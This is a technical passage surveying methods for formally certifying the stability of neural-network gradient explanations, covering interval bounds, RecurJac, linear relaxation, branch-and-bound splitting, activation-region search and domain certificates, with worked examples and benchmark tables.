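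The two papers disagree about pooling and batch normalisation. Wicker and colleagues exclude both as unsuited to the backward pass. Zhang and colleagues point out that average pooling and batch normalisation are affine, so they can be merged into the weights, and that max-pooling is a combination of ReLUs:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

This removes the obstacle in principle, although the extra ReLU units add looseness of their own.

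Rounding matters more for gradients than for predictions. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, gives the example of a range from 0.00000001 to 0.00000002 that rounds to zero in low precision. If the next weight is 1,000, the resulting range is also zero when it should reach 0.00002. ReluVal avoids this by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. Such an error usually starts small in a prediction, but it can be large immediately in a gradient because the sign of a pre-activation determines whether a ReLU's slope is 0 or 1. Suppose a box for the one-input function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) runs from −0.000000001 to 0.4. If the lower limit rounds to zero and the program counts the first unit as on, it reports a constant gradient of 1 and certifies δ = 0, although the true spread is 1.

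### From a box of gradients to a certificate

The backward pass produces a box of gradients, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each feature i. These limits give several certificates without further computation on the network.

A region certificate can use δᵢ = uᵢ − lᵢ, because no two gradients in the region differ by more than that in feature i. A ball certificate compares each gradient only with g(x₀), so it can use the larger of uᵢ − gᵢ(x₀) and gᵢ(x₀) − lᵢ, which can be as small as half of uᵢ − lᵢ. In the example above, both values are 3 for each feature, because g(x₀) = (4, −2) is at a corner of the box of gradient bounds.

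In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to produce a particular explanation. Wicker and colleagues count the attack as successful if the mean squared difference between the new explanation and the target is at most a threshold τ. To rule out such an attack, they find the point in the gradient box closest to the target. For each feature, they take the target's value if it lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, and otherwise the nearer limit. If the mean squared difference between this point and the target exceeds τ, no attack within the region can succeed. For the box [1, 4] × [−2, 1] and the target (0, 1), which attributes the output entirely to x₂, the closest point is (1, 1). Its mean squared difference from the target is 0.5, so the certificate holds for any τ below 0.5.

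The target (4, 1) shows how this can fail. It lies inside the box, so the verifier can't exclude it for any τ, even though the only gradients that occur, (4, −2) and (1, 1), each have a mean squared difference of 4.5 from it. The limits for each feature are exact, but the box also contains combinations of gradient values that the network never produces.

An untargeted attack only has to move the explanation far from the original. The verifier therefore finds the point in the box furthest from g(x₀) by taking, for each feature, whichever of lᵢ and uᵢ is further from gᵢ(x₀). The printed formula uses the upper limit in both cases. In the example, the furthest point is (1, 1), which has a mean squared difference of 9 from (4, −2), so no attack succeeds if τ is above 9.

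Wicker and colleagues also outline a certificate based on cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two explanations. They bound the numerator and the lengths in the formula separately, which loosens the result because a single gradient may not reach both extremes. The certificate gives no guarantee if the box bounding the gradients contains the zero vector.

### Why the limits are loose

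The one-input function f shows the problem in its simplest form. On the region from −1 to 2, the two pre-activations x and x − 0.5 range from −1 to 2 and from −1.5 to 1.5. Both units are unstable. If s₁ and s₂ are their slopes, the gradient is s₁ − s₂, and interval arithmetic gives

[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

The certified δ is 2, while the true spread is 1. The verifier therefore returns "unknown" for the true claim that the gradient varies by at most 1.5 on this region.

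The lower limit of −1 would need s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1. This combination is impossible because the second unit is on only when x is above 0.5, where the first unit is on too. Interval arithmetic still includes it because the method lets the two slopes vary independently. Liu and colleagues give the same reason for loose limits on predictions, which is that intervals do not capture dependencies among hidden units. If the region contains only one of the two kinks, one slope is constant and the limits are exact. For x from 0.1 to 2, for example, they are 0 and 1.

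Dependencies can also get lost in the forward pass, as they did when plain intervals gave y₁ an upper limit of 1.12 instead of 1.10. A loose forward pass widens the gradient bounds by making stable units look unstable. An example is the gradient of y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄ in the two-input network, over all inputs within 0.2 of (2, 1). Plain intervals put the pre-activation of z₄ between −2.2 and 0.2, so the backward pass must allow both slopes and gives a range of −10 to −7 for ∂y₂/∂x₁. But z₁ and z₂ are both on throughout this box, so the pre-activation of z₄ equals x₁ − 3x₂, which is between −1.8 and −0.2. The unit is therefore always off, and forward limits tight enough to show this give the exact derivative, which is −8 throughout the box.

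They can't help with f, where the pre-activation ranges are already exact. All the looseness there comes from the backward pass.

### RecurJac and linear relaxation

Interval bounds on gradients are older than certified explanations. ReluVal computed them in 2018 with essentially the same backward pass, to decide which input range to split next and to find inputs in which the output only rises or only falls. Fast-Lip, from the same year, also bounded the derivatives of ReLU networks layer by layer. Zhang and colleagues reported that Fast-Lip's bounds were useful for verifying predictions only in networks with fewer than four layers, and they developed RecurJac in response.

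RecurJac tightens its bounds by using derivatives whose sign is known. If the output's derivative with respect to a unit is negative throughout the box, for example, the sign of the next weight determines which end of the unit's slope range gives the largest result and which gives the smallest. RecurJac fixes the slope at the end that matches the bound being computed, then multiplies the weight matrices on either side of the layer into one. This leaves a problem with one fewer layer, and the algorithm repeats the step.

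RecurJac gives a tighter bound than the interval method in the two-input network for inputs within 0.1 of (3, 1). Here z₄ really is unstable, while z₁, z₂ and z₃ are on. Let s be the slope of z₄. The interval method first computes the derivatives of y₂ with respect to z₁ and z₂, which are −2 + s and −6 − 2s. It stores these as [−2, −1] and [−8, −6] and adds them to get [−10, −7] for the derivative with respect to x₁. But −10 can't occur, because the first derivative is −2 only if s = 0 and the second is −8 only if s = 1. RecurJac merges the first two weight matrices before it uses the range of s, so the derivative becomes −8 − s. This lies between −9 and −8, and both values occur.

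If a derivative may be positive or negative, RecurJac falls back on plain intervals. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, improved this case. Let J be a derivative that lies between L < 0 and U > 0, and let s be an unknown slope between 0 and 1. RecurJac knows only that sJ is between L and U. Shi and colleagues use two sloping lines instead:

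(LU − LJ)/(U − L) ≤ sJ ≤ (UJ − LU)/(U − L).

Because the limits still contain J, later steps can cancel it against other terms. For example, suppose two units in a layer have the same derivative J, between −1 and 1. One is unstable, with slope s between 0 and 1, and receives the input with weight 1. The other is on and receives the input with weight −½. The gradient is then sJ − J/2. RecurJac bounds the two terms separately and adds their ranges, which gives [−1.5, 1.5]. The linear limits are (J − 1)/2 ≤ sJ ≤ (J + 1)/2, so subtracting J/2 cancels J and gives [−0.5, 0.5].

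Shi and colleagues proved that no other pair of lines is tighter for a single unit. They bound the Clarke Jacobian, which at a kink contains the gradients on all sides and everything between them, so their bounds also hold where the ordinary gradient is undefined.

| Derivative | Best possible range | Plain intervals | RecurJac | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∂y₂/∂x₁ within 0.2 of (2, 1) | −8 | −10 to −7 | −8 | −8 |
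| ∂y₂/∂x₁ within 0.1 of (3, 1) | −9 to −8 | −10 to −7 | −9 to −8 | −9 to −8 |
| sJ − J/2, with s and J independent | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Gradient of f from −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |

None of the methods improves on [−1, 1] for f. RecurJac and the linear relaxation track how a derivative depends on the layers after it, but f has only one hidden layer, followed by a constant weight vector, so this tracking does not tighten the bound. s₁ and s₂ are connected through the input x, and both methods lose that connection when they replace each pre-activation with a slope range. Splitting the region restores it.

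### Measured tightness and time

Both groups tested their methods mainly on local Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the outputs can change within a box. If distance is measured as the largest change in any one feature, the constant is the largest sum of absolute derivatives that any output reaches in the box. It limits the size of the gradient, not how much it varies, so a linear model with steep slopes has a large Lipschitz constant and a δ of zero. A bound C on the constant implies that two gradients of the same output differ by at most 2C, summed over all features, but it is normally better to derive δ from the separate limits on each derivative, which both methods also compute.

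On one of the small networks that Shi and colleagues tested, with 16 inputs and three layers of up to 32 units, an exact solver found a constant of 12.13, while the linear relaxation gave 12.28 and RecurJac gave 12.38. The table shows bounds for larger networks, averaged over 100 test images. The simple bound is the product of the norms of the weight matrices, so it does not depend on the box.

| Network | Simple bound | RecurJac | Linear relaxation | Time for linear relaxation |
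|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

The advantage over RecurJac grows from a factor of 1.6 on the smallest of these networks to 28 on the last. RecurJac was much faster on the first network, taking 0.2 seconds per image. Splitting on unstable units took 52 seconds and lowered the first bound further, from 688 to 397.

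A tighter relaxation of each unit doesn't guarantee a tighter bound for the whole network. On a two-layer network with synthetic data, RecurJac's bound of 15.45 was slightly better than the 16.00 from linear relaxation without splitting. At eight layers, linear relaxation gave the better bound, 36 compared with 195 for RecurJac.

The exact constants of the image networks are unknown, so these results rank the methods but don't show how loose the best bound is. The bounds are still discouragingly large. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the bound allows an average derivative of about 340 for each of the 3,072 input values. Shi and colleagues say that deep residual networks for ImageNet, with tens of convolutional layers, remain out of reach.

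Zhang and colleagues had already reported that RecurJac could bound a ten-layer CIFAR network with up to 2,048 units per layer in 10.5 seconds on one processor core. Fast-Lip, which gives looser bounds, took 2.4 seconds. They also note that finding the largest sum of absolute derivatives is NP-complete even with one hidden layer, if each slope can vary freely within its range. In that setting, the limits of a single derivative are easy to compute. The upper limit, for example, uses the upper end of the slope range for each unit that raises the derivative and the lower end for each unit that reduces it. This difference in difficulty is another reason to read δ from the separate limits.

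One of their experiments concerned the gradient directly. They trained networks with 2 to 10 layers on MNIST and took 500 images of the digit 1. Around each image, they looked for the largest radius within which at least one partial derivative of the score for "1" provably never reaches zero. Within that radius the explanation can't vanish, which is a target exclusion with the zero vector as the unwanted explanation. For the two-layer network the proof covered the entire input space. The radius shrank as the networks became deeper. (These networks used leaky ReLU, with a slope of 0.3 in place of 0 for negative inputs, which makes a zero gradient less likely.)

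### Boxes without a centre

Wicker and colleagues usually write the box as [x − ε, x + ε], but their computation uses only its lower and upper limits, as do RecurJac and the linear relaxation. A region certificate therefore doesn't need a data point at the centre, and each side of the box can have its own width. The interval method takes four forward passes for both a tiny ball and a whole domain, but wider ranges make more units unstable.

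Once every unit is unstable, widening the box further doesn't change the bounds, because a ReLU's slope always lies in [0, 1]. For f, the bounds of −1 and 1 hold for every real input. Zhang and colleagues also found that, in trained networks, their local Lipschitz bounds levelled off as the radius grew, approaching a constant that holds globally. This constant was large, but orders of magnitude below the product of the weight norms.

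Shi and colleagues used uncentred regions to test whether a network's confidence that a person has a high income always rises with a given feature. They used the Adult data and a network of four layers, with 512 units in each hidden layer. For each of the first 100 people in the test set, they let one feature range from its lowest to its highest value in the data and kept the others fixed. For age, the region therefore contains versions of the same person at every age in the data, wherever the person's real age lies in that range. If the lower limit of the derivative is positive, the confidence provably rises over the whole range.

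| Feature | Proved rising, RecurJac | Proved rising, linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved, for any person or feature, that the confidence always falls as the feature increases. The result for working hours is strong: for 98 of 100 people, no change in hours alone can produce an explanation in which longer hours count against a high income. This is again a target exclusion, and it does not show how much the derivative varies or cover people who differ in two features at once.

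The unproved cases are harder to interpret, since a proof may fail only because the bounds were too loose. For eight people, the confidence rises with age throughout the range, but RecurJac could not prove it. Loose bounds may also explain the failed proofs for capital gains and losses, from which Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned little monotonicity in those features. A search for inputs with a negative derivative would have distinguished a lack of monotonicity from loose bounds.

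### Current tools

The linear relaxation is now part of standard software. The open-source library auto_LiRPA, which is at the core of α,β-CROWN, has supported bounding Jacobians and local Lipschitz constants since November 2022, according to its project page. The library also offers several ways to compute the forward limits. According to its *Examples* page, for the outputs of one small demonstration network, plain intervals are usually very loose, the linear method CROWN is reasonably tight and almost instant, and α-CROWN, which also optimises the slopes of the bounding lines, gives the tightest bounds within a few seconds.

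α,β-CROWN itself is no longer limited to statements about a network's predictions. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain, it takes any function built from operations it supports, such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs, and tries to prove that the function is positive throughout a box. It first computes a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the given one. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to find, since each input with a positive coefficient takes its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient its highest. If that minimum isn't positive, the tool splits the box and tries again, with tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. Li and colleagues apply it to control problems, such as proving that a learned controller is stable, and report that it also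 handles conditions containing Jacobians.

A stability certificate for an explanation fits the same form. For a ball certificate, the user writes the backward pass as part of the function and asks the tool to prove, for each feature i, that

δ − (gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x₀)) > 0 and δ + (gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x₀)) > 0.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which makes 1,568 inequalities, two per pixel. The interval method bounds all 784 derivatives in one backward pass, but it can't improve an inconclusive answer without splitting.

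A region certificate compares two inputs but needs only one copy of the network. Because the inputs vary independently within the region, the largest difference between their gradients in feature i is the maximum of gᵢ minus its minimum, and the verifier can bound each separately. This doesn't work for a domain certificate, where the two inputs must stay within ε of each other.

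## Splitting a region until the answer is exact

For x between −1 and 2, interval bounds put the gradient of f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) between −1 and 1, although it only takes the values 0 and 1. Cutting the region at x = 0 removes the error. To the left of the cut, both units are off and the gradient is 0. To the right, the first unit is on and the second can still be on or off, so the bound is 1 − [0, 1] = [0, 1]. The two pieces together give [0, 1], so the certified spread falls from 2 to its true value of 1. The verifier can now prove that the gradient varies by at most 1.5 on this region, which it could not do before.

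Branch and bound repeats this step on every piece that is not yet settled. Any cut between 0 and 0.5 works here because it separates the two kinks, but a cut at x = 1 achieves nothing because the left piece still contains both and keeps the range from −1 to 1.

### Cutting the box or fixing a neuron

For f, cutting the box at x = 0 is equivalent to fixing the first unit on or off. With more inputs, the two kinds of split can differ. In the two-input network, for example, the unit z₂ switches along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, which no cut parallel to the sides of a box can match.

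Fixing a neuron helps only if the verifier also uses the constraint this places on the input. Suppose it sets the slope of f's first unit to 0 and changes nothing else. The second slope can still be anything in [0, 1], so the gradient lies in [−1, 0]. Setting the first slope to 1 gives [0, 1], so the combined range is as wide as before. Adding the condition x ≤ 0 to the first case narrows the range because it forces the second unit off as well.

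Once the state of every unstable neuron is fixed, the gradient is constant. A linear program can then check whether any input satisfies all the conditions at once. The two units of f have four combinations of states. The combination behind the false lower limit of −1 requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5, so the verifier discards it. The other three give gradients of 0, 1 and 0. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2ᵏ combinations, so the procedure always ends with the exact range.

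Repeatedly halving boxes may never give an exact answer. The function ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(2x) and its gradient are 0 everywhere. Both units switch at x = 0, but interval arithmetic treats their slopes as independent, so it bounds the gradient by [−1, 1] on any interval with 0 inside it. If a verifier starts with the region from −1 to 2 and always cuts at the midpoint, it never cuts exactly at 0, so one piece keeps the bound [−1, 1] however small it becomes. Splitting instead on whether one of the neurons is active gives the exact answer in one step.

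Predictions don't have this problem, because a network's output hardly changes over a small enough box. Gradients in networks with a smooth activation function such as tanh don't have it either, because the range of each slope shrinks along with the box.

Cutting the box is still attractive when there are few inputs. Halving every side once produces 2ᵈ boxes for d features, which is 4 boxes for two features but about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which describes a widely used exact verifier, reports that researchers checked whether a navigation network could send a robot into endless loops. They divided the network's low-dimensional input space into regions and used Marabou to search them in parallel.

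For images, fixing neurons is the better choice as long as the ball is small enough to leave few of them unstable. Ten unstable neurons produce at most 1,024 cases, whatever the number of pixels. Standard tools already provide the information needed to find the unstable neurons. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verifiers in the CROWN family compute guaranteed limits for every neuron and that users can extract them for other purposes.

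The count of 2ᵏ is also too high when there are few inputs, because most combinations are impossible. Twenty straight lines divide a plane into at most 211 pieces, so a network with two inputs and 20 unstable neurons in a single hidden layer has at most 211 activation regions in the box, rather than 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

### Combining the pieces

How the verifier puts the pieces back together depends on the property:

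| Property | Test on each piece alone | Test across all pieces | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball certificate | Every gradient is within δ of g(x₀) | None | One input |
| Region certificate | None is sufficient | For each feature, the highest upper limit minus the lowest lower limit is at most δ | Two inputs, often from different pieces |
| Target exclusion | No gradient lies in B | None | One input |

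For a ball certificate, the verifier compares every piece with the same fixed gradient. It can therefore delete each piece that passes, and separate machines can work on separate pieces without exchanging results.

A region certificate doesn't allow this. The gradient of f is 0 everywhere from −1 to 0, and 1 everywhere from 0 to 0.5. Each piece has a region certificate with δ = 0, but their union has no certificate for any δ below 1. The verifier must therefore store the lowest and highest limits over all pieces, including the finished ones.

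So the verifier shouldn't stop splitting a piece just because the spread within it is small. A better test uses gradients at sampled inputs. The gradient of f is 0 at x = −0.5 and 1 at x = 0.25, so its true range includes both values. The verifier can drop any piece whose limits lie between 0 and 1, because that piece can't widen the range, and work only on the others. It proves the certificate once the limits over all pieces are at most δ apart, and refutes it once two sampled gradients differ by more than δ. For δ = 0.5, the inputs −0.5 and 0.25 refute the claim before any splitting. For a 784-pixel image, the verifier must track these ranges for every pixel, and the derivative for one pixel can force it to split a piece that is already settled for the other 783.

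Splitting can help exclude a target even when the limits for each feature are already exact. In the box of all inputs within 0.01 of (0.51, 0.50), the gradient of y₁ has exact limits of [1, 4] × [−2, 1]. The target (4, 1) lies within these limits, so they can't exclude it. Fixing z₂ leaves a single gradient in each case, (4, −2) or (1, 1), so the verifier can exclude the target for any τ below 4.5. It has to test the two cases separately, because merging their limits would bring back the original ones. Splitting the input box instead would never exclude the target, because some smaller box always straddles the diagonal.

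### Walking from one activation region to the next

If the pieces are activation regions, the gradient on each piece is constant and needs no bounding. Munakata, Urban and colleagues (2022) used this fact in *Verifying Attention Robustness of Deep Neural Networks against Semantic Perturbations* to build what they describe as the first verifier for changes in saliency maps. They ask how much an image's brightness can change, how dense a patch over part of it can be, or how far it can shift before its saliency map differs from the expected one by more than δ. In one example, changing the brightness of a handwritten "8" leaves the network's label the same, but the saliency map becomes badly distorted.

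The image is fixed, and only the amounts of the changes vary. Munakata and colleagues write the changes as additional ReLU layers in front of the network, with 1,568 units in total. The combined network has only two inputs, for example the change in brightness and the density of the patch, so the search takes place in a plane instead of a 784-dimensional space. However, a proof covers only images that these two changes can produce, so it does not cover an attacker who alters pixels individually.

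The two-input network shows how the search works. Let the input be (0.51, 0.50) at first, with β ≥ 0 raising both values equally, like brightness, and θ ≥ 0 raising only x₂, like a patch. The difference x₁ − x₂ is 0.01 − θ, so z₂ switches off at θ = 0.01 whatever β is, and no other unit switches. The (β, θ) plane therefore has two activation regions, where the gradients of y₁ are (4, −2) and (1, 1). One sample from each region gives the exact answer. If the explanation should stay the same, it is stable for any δ below 3 under every increase in brightness, but only under patches with θ below 0.01.

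One sample is enough because neither of the maps being compared changes within a region. The original network's units keep the same states throughout the region, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is constant. The paper derives this by dividing one derivative by another, which is invalid when several pixels change together, but the conclusion follows directly from the fixed states. The expected map is also constant, because a change in brightness should not change the explanation.

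A shift is different, because the explanation should move with the image. Within a region, the actual map stays constant but the expected map moves as the shift changes, so the difference between them varies. This difference is a convex function of the parameters, so its maximum lies at a corner of the region. Finding its minimum requires a convex optimiser.

The search begins in the region that contains the unmodified image. For each unit that could switch, a linear program determines whether the region touches the boundary where that unit switches. If it does, the search adds the region on the other side to the queue. Full traversal continues until it has visited every region within the permitted range of parameters. Since it compares every map with the one expected from the original image, a complete pass gives a kind of ball certificate for that range.

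Munakata and colleagues also developed a faster search for the outermost robust boundary. It moves outward from the original image until the difference reaches δ, then follows the border between passing and failing regions, skipping most of the interior. If the first border it reaches surrounds an enclave of failing regions among passing ones, the search goes around the enclave until it returns to its original line farther out, then continues outward.

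The outermost boundary shows how far the image can change before its explanation becomes unstable, but it doesn't certify everything inside, because the search may have skipped an unstable enclave. Munakata and colleagues guarantee that the search will find the boundary only if the boundary separates the original image from the opposite corner of the parameter space.

For each network size, they tested ten images of handwritten digits and ten of clothing, each with three pairs of changes, for a total of 60 problems. Each problem had a two-hour time limit and a 30-gigabyte memory limit.

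| Search | Neurons | All visited regions passed | Some region failed | Timed out | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full traversal | 100 | 13 | 22 | 25 | 0 |
| Full traversal | 200 | 11 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| Outermost boundary | 100 | 14 | 35 | 11 | 0 |
| Outermost boundary | 200 | 19 | 27 | 14 | 0 |
| Outermost boundary | 400 | 30 | 13 | 17 | 0 |
| Outermost boundary | 800 | 28 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
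| Outermost boundary | 2,028 | 15 | 4 | 33 | 8 |
| Outermost boundary | 14,824 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

Even with 100 neurons and two parameters, full traversal ran out of time on 25 of the 60 problems. Following the boundary reduced the timeouts to 11. The same search, applied to changes in the predicted label, finished all 60 problems on every network up to 2,028 neurons, so the explanation was much harder to verify than the prediction. Part of the reason is that the gradient jumps from one region to the next, so the difference may never be exactly δ. The search therefore treats any region where the difference is within 0.2 of δ as part of the boundary. Munakata and colleagues found that this margin made the search explore more regions than necessary.

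The number of passes rises from 14 at 100 neurons to 30 at 400, but this doesn't show that the larger networks have more stable explanations. All the tests used δ = 3.0 on gradients that were not scaled to a common size, and a network with smaller gradients passes such a test more easily.

The median time grew exponentially with the number of neurons for every version of the search. Munakata and colleagues conclude that very large networks will need approximate bounds, which can settle many activation regions at once.

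### Bounding a gradient over a whole state space

Control engineers have used such bounds to prove statements about the gradient over a complete domain. Their aim is safe control, and they don't discuss explanations. A control barrier function assigns a number B(x) to each state x of a system, such as the positions and speeds of its parts. If the function is valid, the controller can keep the system among the states where B(x) is at least zero, all of which are safe. When B is a neural network, a verifier has to prove two things: B is negative at every unsafe state, and at every state where B is at least zero, some permitted control satisfies

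∇B(x) · v + B(x) ≥ 0.

Here v is the rate at which the state changes under that control. The condition means that the controller can always stop B's decline at zero, so B can't fall below zero. Checking the condition requires the gradient of B at every such state.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, compute upper and lower limits on B and on each of its derivatives as linear functions of x. They took the idea of a backward pass from Wicker and colleagues and replaced its intervals with linear functions. The difficult step is to multiply two uncertain quantities a and b. Since a − a_min and b − b_min are never negative, neither is their product, and rearranging gives

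ab ≥ a_min·b + b_min·a − a_min·b_min.

The right-hand side is linear in a and b. The two maxima give a second limit of the same kind, and the method uses the average of the two limits.

This helps little with a function like f. For an unstable ReLU, the limits on the slope are still the constants 0 and 1, so the method also gives [−1, 1] until the region is split. For tanh, the limits on the slope are sloping lines, which keep some of the dependence on x. All the experiments used tanh, which has no "on" and "off" states to fix, so only the inputs can be split.

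Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions. A linear function reaches its extremes over a simplex at the corners, so its limits are easy to evaluate. If the limits neither prove nor refute the condition on a simplex, the program cuts the simplex along its longest edge and tries again. It processes many simplices in parallel on a graphics processor. The simplices had to be smallest where B or the left-hand side of the condition was close to zero, and could stay large elsewhere.

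The method verified all six test networks over 100% of their state spaces. Most had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the largest had three layers of 128, 256 and 128. Five of the proofs took between 1.7 and 145 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer with a modest graphics card. The sixth took 36 minutes and required 3,026,098 pieces. dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas, took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two of the problems, compared with 1.7 and 5.8 seconds for the new method, and timed out on two more.

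These systems have few state variables. Several have two, and a cart that balances a pole has four. Halving the width of every piece along each dimension multiplies the number of pieces by 16 in four dimensions, and would multiply it by about a million for a loan application with twenty features.

The barrier condition applies to one state at a time, so the verifier can check each piece separately, as in target exclusion. Taking the lowest and highest derivative bounds across all the pieces would give a region certificate for the entire state space, although Vertovec and colleagues did not try this.

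### Proofs that assume an explanation or an activation pattern

Another kind of proof works in the opposite direction, from the explanation to the prediction. In *Towards Robust Saliency Maps*, Le, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2025) call a network "saliency-robust" if every input that produces a given saliency map, here the plain input gradient, must receive a given class. They combined Marabou with CROWN to prove or refute this property, tested the approach on a synthetic dataset and MNIST, and found the gradient "surprisingly effective" as a certificate of the predicted class.

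Saliency-robustness and stability are independent. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its explanation is perfectly stable, but inputs from both classes produce the same map, so the map can't be used to tell the classes apart. In the two-input network, the gradient jumps, yet every map implies class 1 because all positive inputs belong to that class. A proof of saliency-robustness is a reason to take the map seriously as evidence about the prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that a nearly identical input will have a similar map.

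The activation pattern carries more information than the gradient, since a complete pattern determines the gradient. In the University of Waterloo doctoral thesis *Verifying Explanations for Neural Networks*, Le (2024) reports that existing tools can verify a larger region if the property fixes part of this pattern as well as the distance ε.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, show how this works for predictions. For each MNIST digit, they recorded which units were in the same state (on or off) for at least 99% of the digit's training images. They then restricted Marabou to inputs that matched this pattern. It proved that every possible input matching the pattern for the digit 1 is classified as 1, however far it is from any real image. The pattern matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, or 84%. A looser pattern, with only the units that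 were in the same state for all the training images, matched 99% of the test images but no longer ruled out every misclassification.

They also combined patterns with balls, testing seven MNIST inputs from the 2021 verification competition that were known to have misclassified neighbours within the permitted distance. With the 99% pattern added, Marabou verified six of the seven at ε = 0.3, six times the competition's largest radius. On CIFAR-10, it verified three of seven inputs at ε = 0.12 with a 90% pattern, although each test ruled out only one wrong class.

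At these larger radii, Marabou proved a narrower claim than the original one. All seven MNIST balls contained misclassified images, so no sound verifier could have certified them in full. The pattern excludes those images from the claim. This is acceptable if the user checks whether each new input matches the pattern, which takes one run of the network. Without that check, an attacker can choose an input that doesn't match.

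A pattern would help a gradient certificate more directly, because every unit it fixes has a known slope, which leaves the verifier fewer unstable neurons to split. If it fixed all the units, δ would be 0. The patterns that Geng and colleagues used leave some units free, so the gradient can still vary among matching inputs, and their experiments don't measure by how much. Fixing patterns also doesn't stop verification from getting harder as networks grow. Le still ran into limits, and part of the thesis is about spreading the underlying solver's work over many machines.

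## Extending a certificate from sampled inputs to a whole domain

Network designers usually verify the balls around a set of test inputs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) explains that designers would ideally want a guarantee for the ball around every relevant input, but nobody has a formal description of the relevant inputs, so the test set serves as an estimate. This is a reasonable way to compare two networks, but it guarantees nothing about a new input.

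The gaps between test inputs are large. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the two closest of MNIST's 10,000 test images differ by 0.33 in some pixel, so a certificate with a radius below 0.33 around one test image covers no other test image. A ball of radius 0.1 fills at most 10⁻⁵⁴⁸ of the space of possible images, and 10,000 such balls together fill at most 10⁻⁵⁴⁴.

Faster verification can't close gaps of this size. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen cut the average time to verify a set of balls from 13 hours to 5 by grouping inputs that the network processes in similar ways. They bound each ball separately up to an intermediate layer, then treat the group as a single set. Their method verifies predictions, and a gradient verifier could share less of the work because the gradient also depends on the slopes in the early layers, which differ from ball to ball.

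### Covering the domain with boxes

Boxes leave no gaps. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, ten boxes of half-width 0.05 fit along each feature, so covering a domain with d features takes 10ᵈ boxes. The table assumes that the verifier needs one millisecond per box:

| Features | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 100,000 | 100 seconds |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3 billion years |
| 784 (MNIST) | 10⁷⁸⁴ | more than 10⁷⁷³ years |

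A verifier can use larger boxes where the gradient hardly varies, so it can cover the domain with fewer boxes than an even grid would need. This reduction hardly matters for five features, and it is rarely enough to make certification practical for 784.

A region certificate for every box is still not a domain certificate, because two neighbours can lie in different boxes. To cover these pairs, the verifier compares each box T with T⁺, the same box enlarged by ε on every side. If x lies in T and x′ is within ε of x, then x′ lies in T⁺. Suppose that the i-th derivative lies between l and u on T, and between l⁺ and u⁺ on T⁺. Then it differs between x and x′ by at most the larger of

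u⁺ − l and u − l⁺.

If this is at most δ for every feature and every box, the domain certificate holds. Each box needs two gradient bounds, and the verifier can check the boxes independently, which it can't do for a region certificate on the whole domain.

For the gradient of y₂ in the two-input network, with both features between 0.1 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the smallest valid δ is 6. Boxes of width 0.1 divide this domain into 81 pieces. In the box where x₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.3 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.2, the gradient is always (−8, 4). The enlarged box also reaches into the two neighbouring activation regions, where the gradients are (−9, 7) and (−2, −2). Both are within 6 of (−8, 4) in each feature, so this box passes for δ = 6. The other 80 also pass if their limits are exact.

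A region certificate on the enlarged box would need δ = 9, because it also compares the gradients (−9, 7) and (−2, −2), which never occur at neighbouring inputs in this domain. Comparing T with T⁺ avoids most such false alarms but not all, since it still includes pairs of inputs as far apart as the width of the box plus ε. The verifier can split a box that fails for this reason.

### Two copies of the network

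The verifier can avoid these extra pairs altogether by treating the pair itself as the unknown. It searches for x and x′ in D with

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and |gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x′)| > δ for some feature i.

A proof that no such pair (x, x′) exists is a domain certificate, and any such pair is a counterexample. A tool that accepts only a single box of inputs can use the substitution x′ = x + d, where every entry of d lies between −ε and ε. The combined input (x, d) then varies over a box with twice as many features. When x is near the edge of D, x + d may fall outside it. The search then covers extra pairs, so a proof remains valid, but the user has to check that x + d lies in D before accepting a counterexample.

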